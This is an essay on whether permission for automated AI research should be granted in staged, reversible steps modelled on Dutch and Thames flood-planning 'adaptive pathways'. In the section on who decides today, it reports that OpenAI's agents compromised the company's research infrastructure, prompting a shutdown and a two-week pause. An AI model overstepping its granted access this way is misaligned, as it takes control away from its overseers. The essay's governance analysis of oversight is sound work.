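# Permission for automated AI research: a staged, reversible pathway or a single decision

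## Automated AI research and who decides on it now

Automated AI research, also called AI R&D automation, is research and engineering to improve AI systems that is done partly or fully by AI systems themselves. Computer scientists speculated about it for decades, and in 2026 the leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are giving their own models a growing share of the work of building the next ones. How far this may go depends on permission, meaning a decision, by a government or under a company's own rules, to allow a given kind or degree of automated AI research. Permission can be a single yes-or-no decision, or it can be given in limited stages, each with measurements and limits fixed in advance that the people in charge use to decide when to go on, stop or step back. Planners who deal with floods and rising seas have a method for staged decisions called adaptive pathways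 planning, and the question is whether it would work for AI.

### What the work consists of

An AI model is produced by a training run, a long computation in which the model learns from data. Most of the research is work done around that run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between the two main jobs at an AI company. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, hunt bugs, gather data and build the simulated environments in which models practise. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, listing more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results.

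Improving a model requires most of these steps: having an idea, writing the code to try it, writing evaluations (tests of what a model can do), running the trial at a useful scale, watching for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merging the change into the main training run if it works. A failure at any step can delay the rest, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers work.

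AI systems have taken over these steps unevenly, starting with code. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code made up the largest part of what OpenAI's researchers got from their agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. By August the same researchers also relied on agents for technical help and for watching training runs, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Agents' success varies even within engineering. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of those checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that serves a finished model to its users. AI systems also do part of the evaluation work. Toner and colleagues describe companies using language models at massive scale to grade other models' answers and to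 filter training data.

People have kept a larger role in generating ideas than in other parts of AI research, though perhaps not for long. High-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI in August, and staff there set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In later interviews, OpenAI researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This testimony covers only a handful of ideas at one company, but it suggests that a rule that assumes people supply the ideas could soon be outdated.

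### The feedback loop

A better agent shortens the time between an idea and a tested result. The results go into the next model, which makes a better agent. If people were no longer involved, an AI system would design and develop its own successor, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable. But even without full automation, the loop operates whenever a model saves its developers time on the next one. Whether each cycle is faster than the last is an open question.

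*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's overall capability as the product of the computing power spent on training it and the accumulated improvements in method that make each unit of computing power go further. Agents help researchers find improvements in method, but this doesn't give them more chips, which they need both to train models and to test the improvements. Each new improvement also takes more work than the last, because the easy ones are found first. Agents therefore have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of AI progress as a whole, and their help has to keep growing for the faster pace to last. Depending on how strong these constraints are, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could keep accelerating, continue at a steady pace or fade out.

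Toner and colleagues give two reasons why people outside the companies should care about automated AI research. First, as AI systems do more of the research, people understand less of it and find it harder to notice a fault or an unwanted goal in the resulting model. Second, if progress speeds up, researchers, executives and governments have less time to see what a new system can do and to respond. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company that stops to check may fall behind its competitors.

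### What is agreed and what is in dispute

Hardly anyone disputes that AI research is being automated. After employees of AI companies called for the means to pace this research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the claim and found empirical support for rapid movement towards full automation. How much faster AI improves as a result is still poorly known.

The closest outside look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to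 AI assistance. Lorica also lists weaknesses in these findings. The estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. IFP noted that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's own tests showed a recent speed-up but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking did not. AI probably does speed up AI progress in at least one leading company, but nobody can yet say with confidence by how much.

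Even exact data on how much time agents save researchers would not settle the question for a regulator, because people disagree about how much a given productivity gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that speeding up researchers fivefold would be enough. Cotra, using simple assumptions, puts the initial requirement at between fourfold and ninefold.

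*When AI Builds AI* draws on a workshop that examined why such disagreements persist. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held it behind closed doors over a day and a half in July 2025, with AI researchers, forecasters and policy specialists from companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with firm views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very high automation and to systems far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that levels off before AI matches people in every important area.

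Toner and colleagues found that the camps often talked past each other because they had different pictures of the process in mind, and they sketch four:

- **Explosion.** AI takes on an ever larger fraction of the research, the productivity gains compound, and bottlenecks give way soon after they appear.
- **Fizzle.** Automation spreads just as widely, but each round of effort yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
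- **Amdahl's law.** The name comes from a rule in computing that speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less once the other parts set the pace. Here AI automates coding and running experiments but cannot, say, devise whole research programmes, so people stay closely involved and progress stays manageable.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps calling for new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

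The workshop found that new evidence may not settle these disagreements, at least in advance, because each camp can explain away what it sees. In 2025 models were clumsy with a mouse and keyboard. One side saw this as a limit to their general intelligence, while the other thought the models lacked decent software tools and would catch up once they had them. People who expect a take-off likewise see its beginning in a rising share of automated tasks, while others see AI working through the tasks that are easiest to specify and check before progress stalls. METR's later figure fits this pattern rather well, since it is strongest for clearly defined tasks, which sceptics would expect AI to speed up first.

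Participants also disagreed about what would follow outside the companies. Some thought that a system able to do AI research would soon be able to do most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field, and this delay would give governments time in which they could act. Participants broadly agreed, however, that the explosive scenarios are possible and justify preparation now.

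Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on how the system works or on how to value the outcomes. Automated AI research involves all three disagreements: experts dispute the odds of a runaway loop, the four pictures give rival accounts of how the system works, and people weigh faster medical discovery against loss of control very differently. A plan built on one forecast will therefore look reckless to some people and pointless to others.

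### Who decides today

AI companies mostly make the decisions about automated AI research themselves. The clearest example is from July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, restored it under tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. No outside body set the conditions for pausing or resuming. OpenAI itself holds that whether to proceed should depend on informed democratic choices, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

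Anthropic has a written policy with a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, but the company itself set the threshold and judges whether its models have reached it. Outsiders can comment on those judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning line. Governments have had little information. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that knowledge of automated AI research came almost wholly from patchy, voluntary disclosure, and that new transparency laws in Europe and California did little to change this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed public measures of its own and said it would embed outside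 evaluators.

### What a permission could cover

Anyone who wanted to take over some of these decisions would have to specify what the permission covers. It could apply to individual models, which are easy to name, but research can move from one model to another. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power allotted to Astra-class training fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost. The restriction may well have achieved its purpose of containing Astra's ability to mount cyberattacks, but it would have done little to slow research in general. A permission tied to a model's public release would miss even more research, since companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

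Permission could instead apply to a training run, which has a beginning and an end and uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's two-week pause was roughly of this type, and other research continued during it. Permission could also apply to an activity. IFP proposes that governments identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and reward companies that exceed a threshold if they move staff and chips to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This targets the danger more directly, but someone has to see inside the company to know which activities are under way.

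The remaining candidate is the degree of autonomy. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. A permission might allow level 4 for writing experiment code but only level 3 for choosing which experiments to run. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective, so such a rule would need firmer tests than the current scale.

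### One decision or several

Suppose a medicine helps most patients but damages the liver in a few. A doctor who treats the prescription as a single decision weighs the odds once, then either prescribes the full dose indefinitely or refuses, which protects the liver but leaves the illness untreated. A more careful doctor doesn't need to know in advance how the patient will react. She prescribes a low dose for a month, orders a blood test, and decides beforehand which results will lead her to raise the dose, keep it the same or stop the treatment.

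The month on a low dose is a stage, a limited permission that holds until a test result ends it or the prescription runs out. The liver enzyme in the blood is a signpost, a quantity monitored to learn whether the plan needs to change. The threshold is the condition at which the present arrangement no longer meets its objective, in this case the point where the drug does the patient more harm than good. The trigger is a lower enzyme level at which the doctor must act, before the patient reaches the threshold. In their safety frameworks, AI companies use "capability threshold" for a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, but because the company has to act at that level, it works as a trigger in the sense used here.

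The trigger has to lie far enough short of the threshold to allow for the lead time, which is the time needed to notice a change, decide on a response and carry it out. For the patient, that means the days until the laboratory reports, the doctor reads the result and reaches her by telephone, and the drug leaves her body. For automated AI research, it would include running the evaluations, agreeing on what they show, and securing or halting the systems concerned. Automated AI research is harder to manage than the patient's treatment because rivals gain when a developer stops to test, and because the product of one stage speeds up the next, which shortens the time available to respond. A lead time that was short enough at the start may therefore be too long a few months later.

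## How climate planners build an adaptive pathway

An adaptive pathway is a plan that sets out first actions, later options and the conditions for moving from one to another. Half of the method for building one comes from airport planning.

Airport planners have traditionally forecast demand about twenty years ahead and drawn a detailed blueprint to meet it. *Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) describes cases in which this went wrong. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport adopted a twenty-year plan in 1995 that was obsolete by 1999 because traffic had grown much faster than expected. Montréal opened Mirabel airport in 1975 based on a forecast of 40 million passengers by 2025, and closed it to passengers in 2004. More cautious forecasting would not have prevented both errors, since one forecast was too low and the other too high.

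The research organisation RAND developed an alternative for three Dutch ministries in *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997). Walker, Rahman and Cave then presented it as a general approach to public policy in *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001). They argued that when many futures are plausible, there may be no fixed policy that does well in all of them. Because much of the uncertainty will resolve over time, they recommended choosing a policy that works acceptably across those futures and planning from the outset how to change it. Governments without such a plan still revise their policies, but they do so ad hoc, whenever something unexpected happens.

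Policymakers using this approach first state their objectives and constraints, define success and draft a basic policy. They then look for ways the policy could fail. For each weakness, they either act at once or prepare a response and wait. If they wait, they need signposts and triggers. Ecologists had long practised "adaptive management", treating policies as experiments and learning from the results. According to Kwakkel and colleagues, the main thing this approach added was deciding on the responses in advance.

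They illustrate the idea with a new runway, which can take ten years or more to build. The airport first buys the land. If it still needs the runway, it does the groundwork, and it then starts construction only if demand has held up. An airport that stops after buying the land has spent much less than one that builds a runway it doesn't need.

The approach left much to the planner's judgement because it offered little guidance on finding a policy's weaknesses, ordering actions, or deciding when to act now and when to wait for a trigger. Dutch water planners supplied the missing guidance.

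### How much change a measure can bear

Studies of climate change usually start with scenarios. Researchers assume a certain rise in temperature or sea level, work out the damage and look for measures that would prevent it. The resulting plans depend on those scenarios, so when Dutch meteorologists published a new set in 2006, planners had to revise strategies built on the old one.

Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, first asked how much change the current strategies for three Dutch water management tasks (flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour) could withstand before they no longer met their objectives. They called that point an adaptation tipping point, which is a threshold in the sense used here. They used scenarios only afterwards, to estimate when the country would reach each tipping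 point.

The threshold then depends on the measure and the objective, and the scenario affects only the date. A dike that suffices for up to half a metre of sea-level rise does so whether the sea takes fifty years to rise that far or a hundred. When the forecasts change, the engineers can keep their calculation and revise the date. Policymakers also learned from the study that climate change threatened the supply of fresh water in the west of the country more than it threatened flood safety, and that the water supply was likely to become a problem first.

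A threshold still involves a value judgement. *Adaptation Turning Points*, a policy brief from the research project MEDIATION, points out that somebody has to decide how much risk society will accept, and that people sometimes respond to a threshold by relaxing the objective. Crossing a threshold means that current management is starting to fail by the standard people have set for it, which need not be a catastrophe. *Turning points in climate change adaptation*, by Werners, van Slobbe and colleagues, likewise shifts the question from what climate change will do to whether it will make a policy fail.

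This would suit automated AI research, where experts disagree strongly about dates and speeds. People who expect a runaway loop next year and people who never expect one could in principle agree on the level of AI capability at which a given safeguard stops working, provided they can identify that level.

### From an objective to a map

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues combined the two methods into a ten-step procedure in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). A small invented example shows how it works.

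A town lies behind a dike, and the law limits how often its streets may flood. The planners take this limit as their objective. It has to be this definite because, as Haasnoot and colleagues note, policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether any action is good enough. The planners next ask what would happen if the town did nothing new. Their engineers find that the dike meets the legal standard until the sea reaches a threshold of 0.5 m above its 2030 level.

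The planners then list as many options as they can and discard those that don't work, which leaves two. The town can raise the dike, which takes ten years and protects against up to 0.8 m of sea-level rise, or build a storm-surge barrier across the estuary, which takes thirty years and protects against up to 1.5 m. From 2030, the sea rises steadily by 5 mm a year in a slow case and 10 mm a year in a fast one, so the present dike reaches its limit in 2130 in the slow case and 2080 in the fast one. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the measure's sell-by date and say it only needs to be roughly right.

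A town has to start work before the sell-by date, because building takes time. The table gives the last year in which work on each measure can start.

| Measure | Protects up to | Building time | Latest start (fast / slow rise) | Sell-by date (fast / slow rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present dike | 0.5 m | none | already there | 2080 / 2130 |
| Raised dike | 0.8 m | 10 years | 2070 / 2120 | 2110 / 2190 |
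| Barrier, straight after the present dike | 1.5 m | 30 years | 2050 / 2100 | 2180 / 2330 |
| Barrier, after the raised dike | 1.5 m | 30 years | 2080 / 2160 | 2180 / 2330 |

If the town goes straight to the barrier, it has to commit by 2050 in case the sea rises fast. In that year the sea will be only 20 cm higher than in 2030, and the existing dike will look adequate. If the town raises the dike first, it pays for two projects, but it can put off the barrier until 2080 under fast rise and until 2160 under slow rise. In the meantime it learns how fast the sea is rising and may find that it never needs the barrier. The value of keeping that choice open until more is known is called the option value of waiting. The planners would also have to set a trigger some way below 0.5 m and calculate separately how far below it should be.

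A pathway is one such sequence, in which each measure takes over when the one before it no longer meets the objective. Planners leave out sequences that make no sense, such as starting with the largest project when a small one may be enough. They draw the rest as a pathways map, which looks like a metro map. Each measure is a coloured line running from left to right through time. The line ends at a terminal station, where the measure reaches its threshold, and has transfer stations along the way where planners can change to another measure. The town's map would have three lines, with transfers from the present dike to the raised dike or the barrier, and from the raised dike to the barrier. Two time axes would run below the map, one for slow rise and one for fast.

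Every route on the map meets the objective, but the routes differ in cost and side effects, which planners list on a scorecard beside the map. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* uses a similar map, whose three lines are raising a dike, broadening it and retreating from the coast. It treats the possibility of switching between options as a measure of a plan's flexibility.

The map dates from a year before the ten-step procedure. Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas*, tried it out on the Waas, an imaginary river modelled on a Dutch branch of the Rhine. They simulated a century of weather ten times for each of three climate scenarios and recorded when the accumulated flood damage under each measure passed a limit. With dikes high enough for a flood that has a 1-in-500 chance of occurring each year, damage passed the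 limit after 57 years in the median run.

They then doubled the limit to represent a society that tolerates more flooding, and halved it for one that tolerates less. On the Waas, at least, changing what counted as failure in this way moved the sell-by dates more than switching between climate scenarios did. Anyone setting thresholds for automated AI research should probably expect the same, and spend as much effort on agreeing what the safeguards must achieve as on predicting progress.

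### What to do first

Planners pick two to four routes that suit people with different priorities and look for steps the routes share. They call a step a low-regret action if it is worth taking under most of the futures they consider. For example, the town would repair weak spots in its dike, since it needs a sound dike for at least fifty years in either case.

Some first actions protect nobody today but keep later options open. The town might buy the site where one end of the barrier would stand, and forbid building on the strip of land behind the dike, because a higher dike needs a wider base. If it allows houses on that strip, it may be unable to raise the dike in 2070. This is lock-in, the loss of later options through an earlier step. Similarly, one way to prevent floods in the Waas study was to give the river more room, but towns and farms may have claimed the land by the time the planners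 want it. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore suggested widening the river first and raising the dikes later if necessary, or at least reserving the space.

The finished plan lists what to do immediately, how to keep later options open, and what to monitor. Planners then carry out the first actions and wait.

### Watching and changing course

The town's main signpost is the sea level at its tide gauge. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a study of flooding in New Zealand, recommends adding an early signal to warn planners that the trigger is approaching.

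Contingency actions are responses that planners prepare in advance for such moments. Haasnoot and colleagues adopted three kinds from adaptive policymaking. A defensive action preserves the benefits of the basic plan or meets an outside challenge without changing the plan. If residents lose confidence in the dike after a storm, the town might publish its inspection reports and put emergency pumps in place. A corrective action adjusts the plan, for example by starting to raise the dike five years early because the sea is rising faster than expected. A capitalising action uses an opportunity to improve the plan. If barriers become much cheaper, the town might skip raising the dike.

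Sometimes adjusting a plan is not enough. Kwakkel and colleagues reserve the term "reassessment" for cases where the analysis and assumptions behind a plan are clearly no longer valid. If scientists concluded that the sea could rise by three metres, neither of the town's options would work, and the planners would have to reconsider the objective and perhaps whether the town should stay where it is. RAND's early version required policymakers to write down the limits beyond which their analysis would no longer hold. Recording these limits is useful because officials who have defended a plan for twenty years may otherwise keep correcting it long after they should have dropped it.

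Planners can also strengthen a plan before anything goes wrong, and Kwakkel and colleagues distinguish four ways to do so. Mitigating actions reduce harm that the plan is certain to cause, as when a town creates new mudflats to replace those that a wider dike will cover. Hedging actions deal with harm that is only possible, as when an airport builds a terminal in modules and adds the next one only if passenger numbers grow enough. Seizing actions take opportunities that are certain to arise. Shaping actions try to change outside conditions in the plan's favour, as when an airport advertises to attract more traffic.

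### The Rhine delta

Haasnoot and colleagues tested the whole procedure in 2013 on the lower Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They focused on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that is dammed off from the sea and supplies much of the country with fresh water in dry periods. They defined success as a hundred years with no floods, a water shortage about once in ten years at most, and no harm to nature. In their scenarios, the sea would rise by 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and the population would shrink from 16 million to 12 million or grow to 24 million.

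They estimated that the existing arrangements would supply enough water for about thirty years, and that small improvements would add another ten. Raising the lake by 0.1 m, which the existing structures allow, would be enough until 2050 or 2060. Raising it by 0.6 m would be enough until between 2070 and 2090, and raising it by 1.1 m until after 2100, but either increase would require new infrastructure and deepen shallow waters that many species depend on. If farmers switched to crops that tolerate salt or drought, that would also be enough until after 2100.

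The exercise revealed a conflict between flood protection and water supply. As the sea rises, the lake can drain into it by gravity only if the lake rises too. Very large pumps could keep the lake at its current level, but it then couldn't store extra water for dry summers. Engineers who considered only floods could have left the country unable to use one of its main defences against drought.

The researchers also drew preferred routes for three stereotypes: people who want the government to control the water, people who put nature and equality first, and people who trust markets and technology. These routes diverged early, but Haasnoot and colleagues judged that all three groups could accept more efficient use of water as a first step. The plan therefore begins with efficiency and a more flexible lake level. It adds research into hardier crops and building rules that leave room for a much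 higher lake level, which the country would not need before about 2080. Engineers would adapt sluices and dams when they are due for maintenance, because it costs less then.

This demonstration made many simplifications. No simulation model of the delta was fast enough, so the researchers relied on expert judgement and earlier studies, and assumed that climate and society would change at a constant rate. Newer model results soon moved the sell-by date of the existing arrangements from about thirty years to about fifty. The plan could tolerate a twenty-year error because its first steps were modest and the large ones came later. An equal error in the other direction would have left the country only ten years, a much harder test of the plan.

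The Dutch government's Delta Programme included the case in its guide for planners, so officials evidently found the method usable. It is difficult to establish whether the method produces better results than ordinary planning, because two plans cannot be tried on the Rhine delta at the same time and compared. The plans that governments have since made for real coasts and estuaries in the Netherlands, Britain and New Zealand provide better evidence.

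### What the method takes for granted

The method works only if change is gradual. Suppose the town starts raising its dike in 2070, the last safe year to start under fast rise, when the sea is 0.4 m above its old level. If the rise then doubles to 20 mm a year, the water reaches the 0.5 m limit in 2075, five years before the work is finished. The town is then unprotected even though the planners watched the right signpost and acted on time by their own rules.

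Planners must also be able to measure their signposts. Sea level, land use and population change slowly and are fairly easy to track. The extreme river flows that cause floods are harder to track because they vary so much from year to year that a real trend can stay hidden for a long time, as Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unclear how much warning precedes abrupt change. Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise*, recommend research into whether meaningful early warning signals exist for major instabilities in the climate system.

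The time between the trigger and the threshold must be long enough to build the next defence. A town can plan for a barrier that takes thirty years to build only because the sea takes decades to rise by half a metre. If the sea rose ten times as fast, the town would have to build every defence in advance rather than in stages.

The founding papers mostly assume a single planner. Kwakkel and colleagues deliberately leave aside the problems that arise when several parties have a stake in an airport. Haasnoot and colleagues allow for people with different values, but in their example one government monitors the delta, sets the building rules and pays for the dikes, and nobody gains a competitive advantage by ignoring the monitoring results.

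Finally, the hazard must not react to the plan. Kwakkel and colleagues describe Walker's approach as one for uncertainties that come from forces outside the policymakers' control. People in a delta respond to policy, and the Dutch signposts include what farmers do on their own, but raising a dike does not make the sea rise faster. AI research, however, speeds up with each better model, and AI companies can change what they measure or how they organise their research once they know where a trigger is set.

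## What adaptive pathway plans have achieved in practice

A government can write an adaptive plan and never adopt it. If it does adopt one, decades may pass before any signpost reaches a trigger, and the work that should follow may then start late or not at all. Planners have become fairly good at the early steps, but there is little evidence on the later ones, partly because the most expensive decisions are still to come and partly because governments have been slow to carry out the cheaper ones.

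### The Thames Estuary

London has one of the best-documented plans. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, and about 330 km of walls, embankments and smaller gates protect 1.42 million people from storm tides. The Environment Agency published a plan for these defences in 2012, and its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on the plan's first ten years. Defra, the environment ministry, approved the plan in 2012, according to an earlier agency review.

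The defences have two jobs, each with its own threshold. The Barrier and the walls downstream must hold back a storm tide that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The walls upstream must be high enough for operators to leave the Barrier open on ordinary high tides. Every closure makes the Barrier more expensive to keep reliable and leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. It uses the average height of spring tides, the highest regular tides, to estimate when closures will reach that limit.

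The Environment Agency fixed the heights that the defences must reach in each phase and left only the dates open. It revised the dates in 2023, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 | Date kept, but the agency now allows 10–15 years for planning instead of 5 |
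| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 | Higher projection of sea-level rise and higher baseline for spring tides |
| Choose a long-term option for the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 | More time for planning and approval |
| Have that option in operation | 2070 | 2070 | Date kept |

To keep the dates current, the agency monitors ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of defences, Barrier operation, people and property, erosion and deposition, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. It checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten, and has kept roughly to this schedule. The plan's web page, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), has included a summary of the fifteen-year monitoring review since 6 August 2026.

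The ten-year monitoring review had already pointed to an earlier deadline upstream because of the two indicators for water levels. The agency had switched to the highest scenario in the 2018 national climate projections, in which the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rises by 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. It had also recalculated the baseline from which it measures spring tides, and the new baseline was higher. The measured rise in sea level at Southend had averaged 3.6 mm a year since 1990, well above the average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911 but close to what the 2012 plan had assumed.

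Other indicators that might have prompted a change were too noisy to help. Operators closed the Barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but more than ten times in only two other years. The agency found no statistically significant rise. River flows had increased in 93% of the records covering the past thirty years, but the agency could not tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variation. So no signpost had reached a preset value when the agency moved the upstream deadline by fifteen years. Officials moved it because they had recalculated, at a scheduled review, when the river would reach the limit.

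Better measurement can also show that work can be delayed. The agency found that its old baseline for storm tides had been too high, which suggested that the first raising of flood defences downstream could wait a little, but the agency kept the 2040 date.

One indicator did miss a fixed target. The share of the estuary's fixed defences in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, below the agency's target of at least 98%. The agency prioritised repairs to the substandard defences it maintains, but it maintains only 12% of the fixed defences by number and 39% by length. An 1879 act lets it force other owners to maintain their defences in London, but it has no express power to do so outside London.

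The agency brought forward the date for choosing a long-term option because it concluded that planning and approval would need more time than the 2012 plan allowed. That plan left twenty years between the choice and the opening of a new or upgraded barrier. None of the ten indicators accounts for the change. The agency made a similar correction downstream, where the deadline is the same but planning will take longer, so work has to begin five to ten years sooner. In both cases, the original estimates were wrong about how long institutions would take, not about the sea. A first estimate of how long people will take to agree on a response to automated AI research deserves at least as much suspicion, since nobody has much experience of reaching such an agreement.

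The agency also reopened its choice of options. In 2012 it had favoured either upgrading the existing Barrier at Woolwich or building a new one at Long Reach. A new economic review found that the options now differed much less in costs and benefits, so the agency decided to keep all of them open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach, and to reassess them by 2030. A conventional plan would probably have committed to one of the two favourites by then, and officials would have had to argue for abandoning it.

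The Environment Agency finished a ten-year programme of refurbishing and replacing defences in March 2025. It has also created new habitat with the bird charity RSPB and a port operator, making up for 58 hectares that the agency expected the estuary to lose by 2025. These are useful low-regret actions, but none of the large steps has been taken yet.

### A deadline that may have moved again

The long-term decision may have to be made before 2040. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because operators were closing it more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to thirty years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

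If a new barrier takes thirty years and ministers choose it in 2040, it will open in 2070, ten to twenty years too late. To have it ready by 2060, they would have to commit by 2030. To have it ready by 2050, they needed to commit in 2020, three years before the agency brought the decision forward to 2040. The officials also expect 50 closures a year by 2035, which is the limit the agency set for an average year. The higher walls upstream, which are meant to keep closures down, are not due until 2050.

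The Environment Agency could gain some time by changing how it uses the Barrier. Operators also close it to reduce river flooding in west London, and the agency warned in its *West London Communities Information Page* (2023) that continuing to do so would make the Barrier too unreliable for its original purpose. The 2012 plan proposed phasing out these closures by 2035.

All of this comes from unnamed officials. On the record, the agency has said only that it is assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the Barrier. The report is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 finding that closures had not risen significantly. Either the pattern changed within five years, or the yearly counts varied too much to reveal a rise that was already under way. The second possibility is more worrying for the method, because it would mean that the planners monitored the right signpost and still learned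 of the rise too late.

Money and ownership are further obstacles. The Environment Agency promised to publish a strategy by 2025 for covering the gap between government funds and projected costs, including a new barrier. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the agency was still exploring ways to fund the work at the time of the *Financial Times* report, and that some of its staff doubted the upstream raising was feasible because so many landowners would have to take part. ICE, the professional body for civil engineers, counts more than 3,000 riverbank owners along the Thames. At an ICE meeting, engineers and agency staff discussed whether the work would need new legislation or a special body. London's planners have known for years roughly what they need to build, but the plan did not give them the budget or authority to build it.

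### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has gone further than Britain in giving its plan a legal and financial footing. The Delta Programme began in 2010, and the government took the main decisions on it in 2014. Every year a delta commissioner proposes measures for flood protection, fresh water and land use, and the Water Act requires the government to send the proposal to parliament. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2026* (2025), a letter from the water ministry, submits that year's proposal as part of the budget for the Delta Fund, which pays for the work.

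Every six years, the Delta Programme's partners reassess the national decisions and each region's preferred strategy, according to the programme's website (Deltaprogramma, 2025). Officials also monitor signals between reassessments. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) gives the Delta Programme, the Thames plan and New York City as examples of such monitoring in practice. Planners in these places track social changes, such as population and land use, as well as the climate.

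The Delta Programme's pathways maps are less exact than the one in the 2013 study of the IJsselmeer. They sort measures into short, medium and long term instead of marking the point at which each measure fails. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that where people disagree about goals, planners may do better to start with the order of the measures and leave the thresholds ambiguous. This ambiguity probably makes it easier for ministries, provinces and water boards to agree to a plan. It also makes it hard for outsiders to show that the government has reached a trigger and failed to act.

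The first reassessment produced proposals in 2020. The second, in September 2026, concluded that the Netherlands could not continue on its present course. It followed a summer of drought in which fresh water ran short and salt water pushed inland. *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (Deltaprogramma, 2026) calls for more effort on all three of the programme's tasks because the climate is changing faster than expected. It warns that water management alone will no longer be enough and that people will have to change how they live and use land. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the commissioner wants water spending to rise from about 1% of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%, and says even this would not prevent all the damage.

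The same drought shows that identifying a problem early is not enough if the government carries out its measures late. The 2010 study of Dutch tipping points had already singled out the water supply, and the programme adopted a set of freshwater measures for 2015 to 2021. The national audit office, Algemene Rekenkamer, found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) that almost three quarters of these measures had run late. The delays made them more expensive while the damage to society mounted, and the auditors concluded that the minister had given too little direction.

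Dike building has gone better. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that reinforcement was generally on schedule to meet the legal standard by 2050, though progress and efficiency needed attention. In a later debate there, however, a member complained that the Delta Fund already had too little money for the measures it was meant to pay for.

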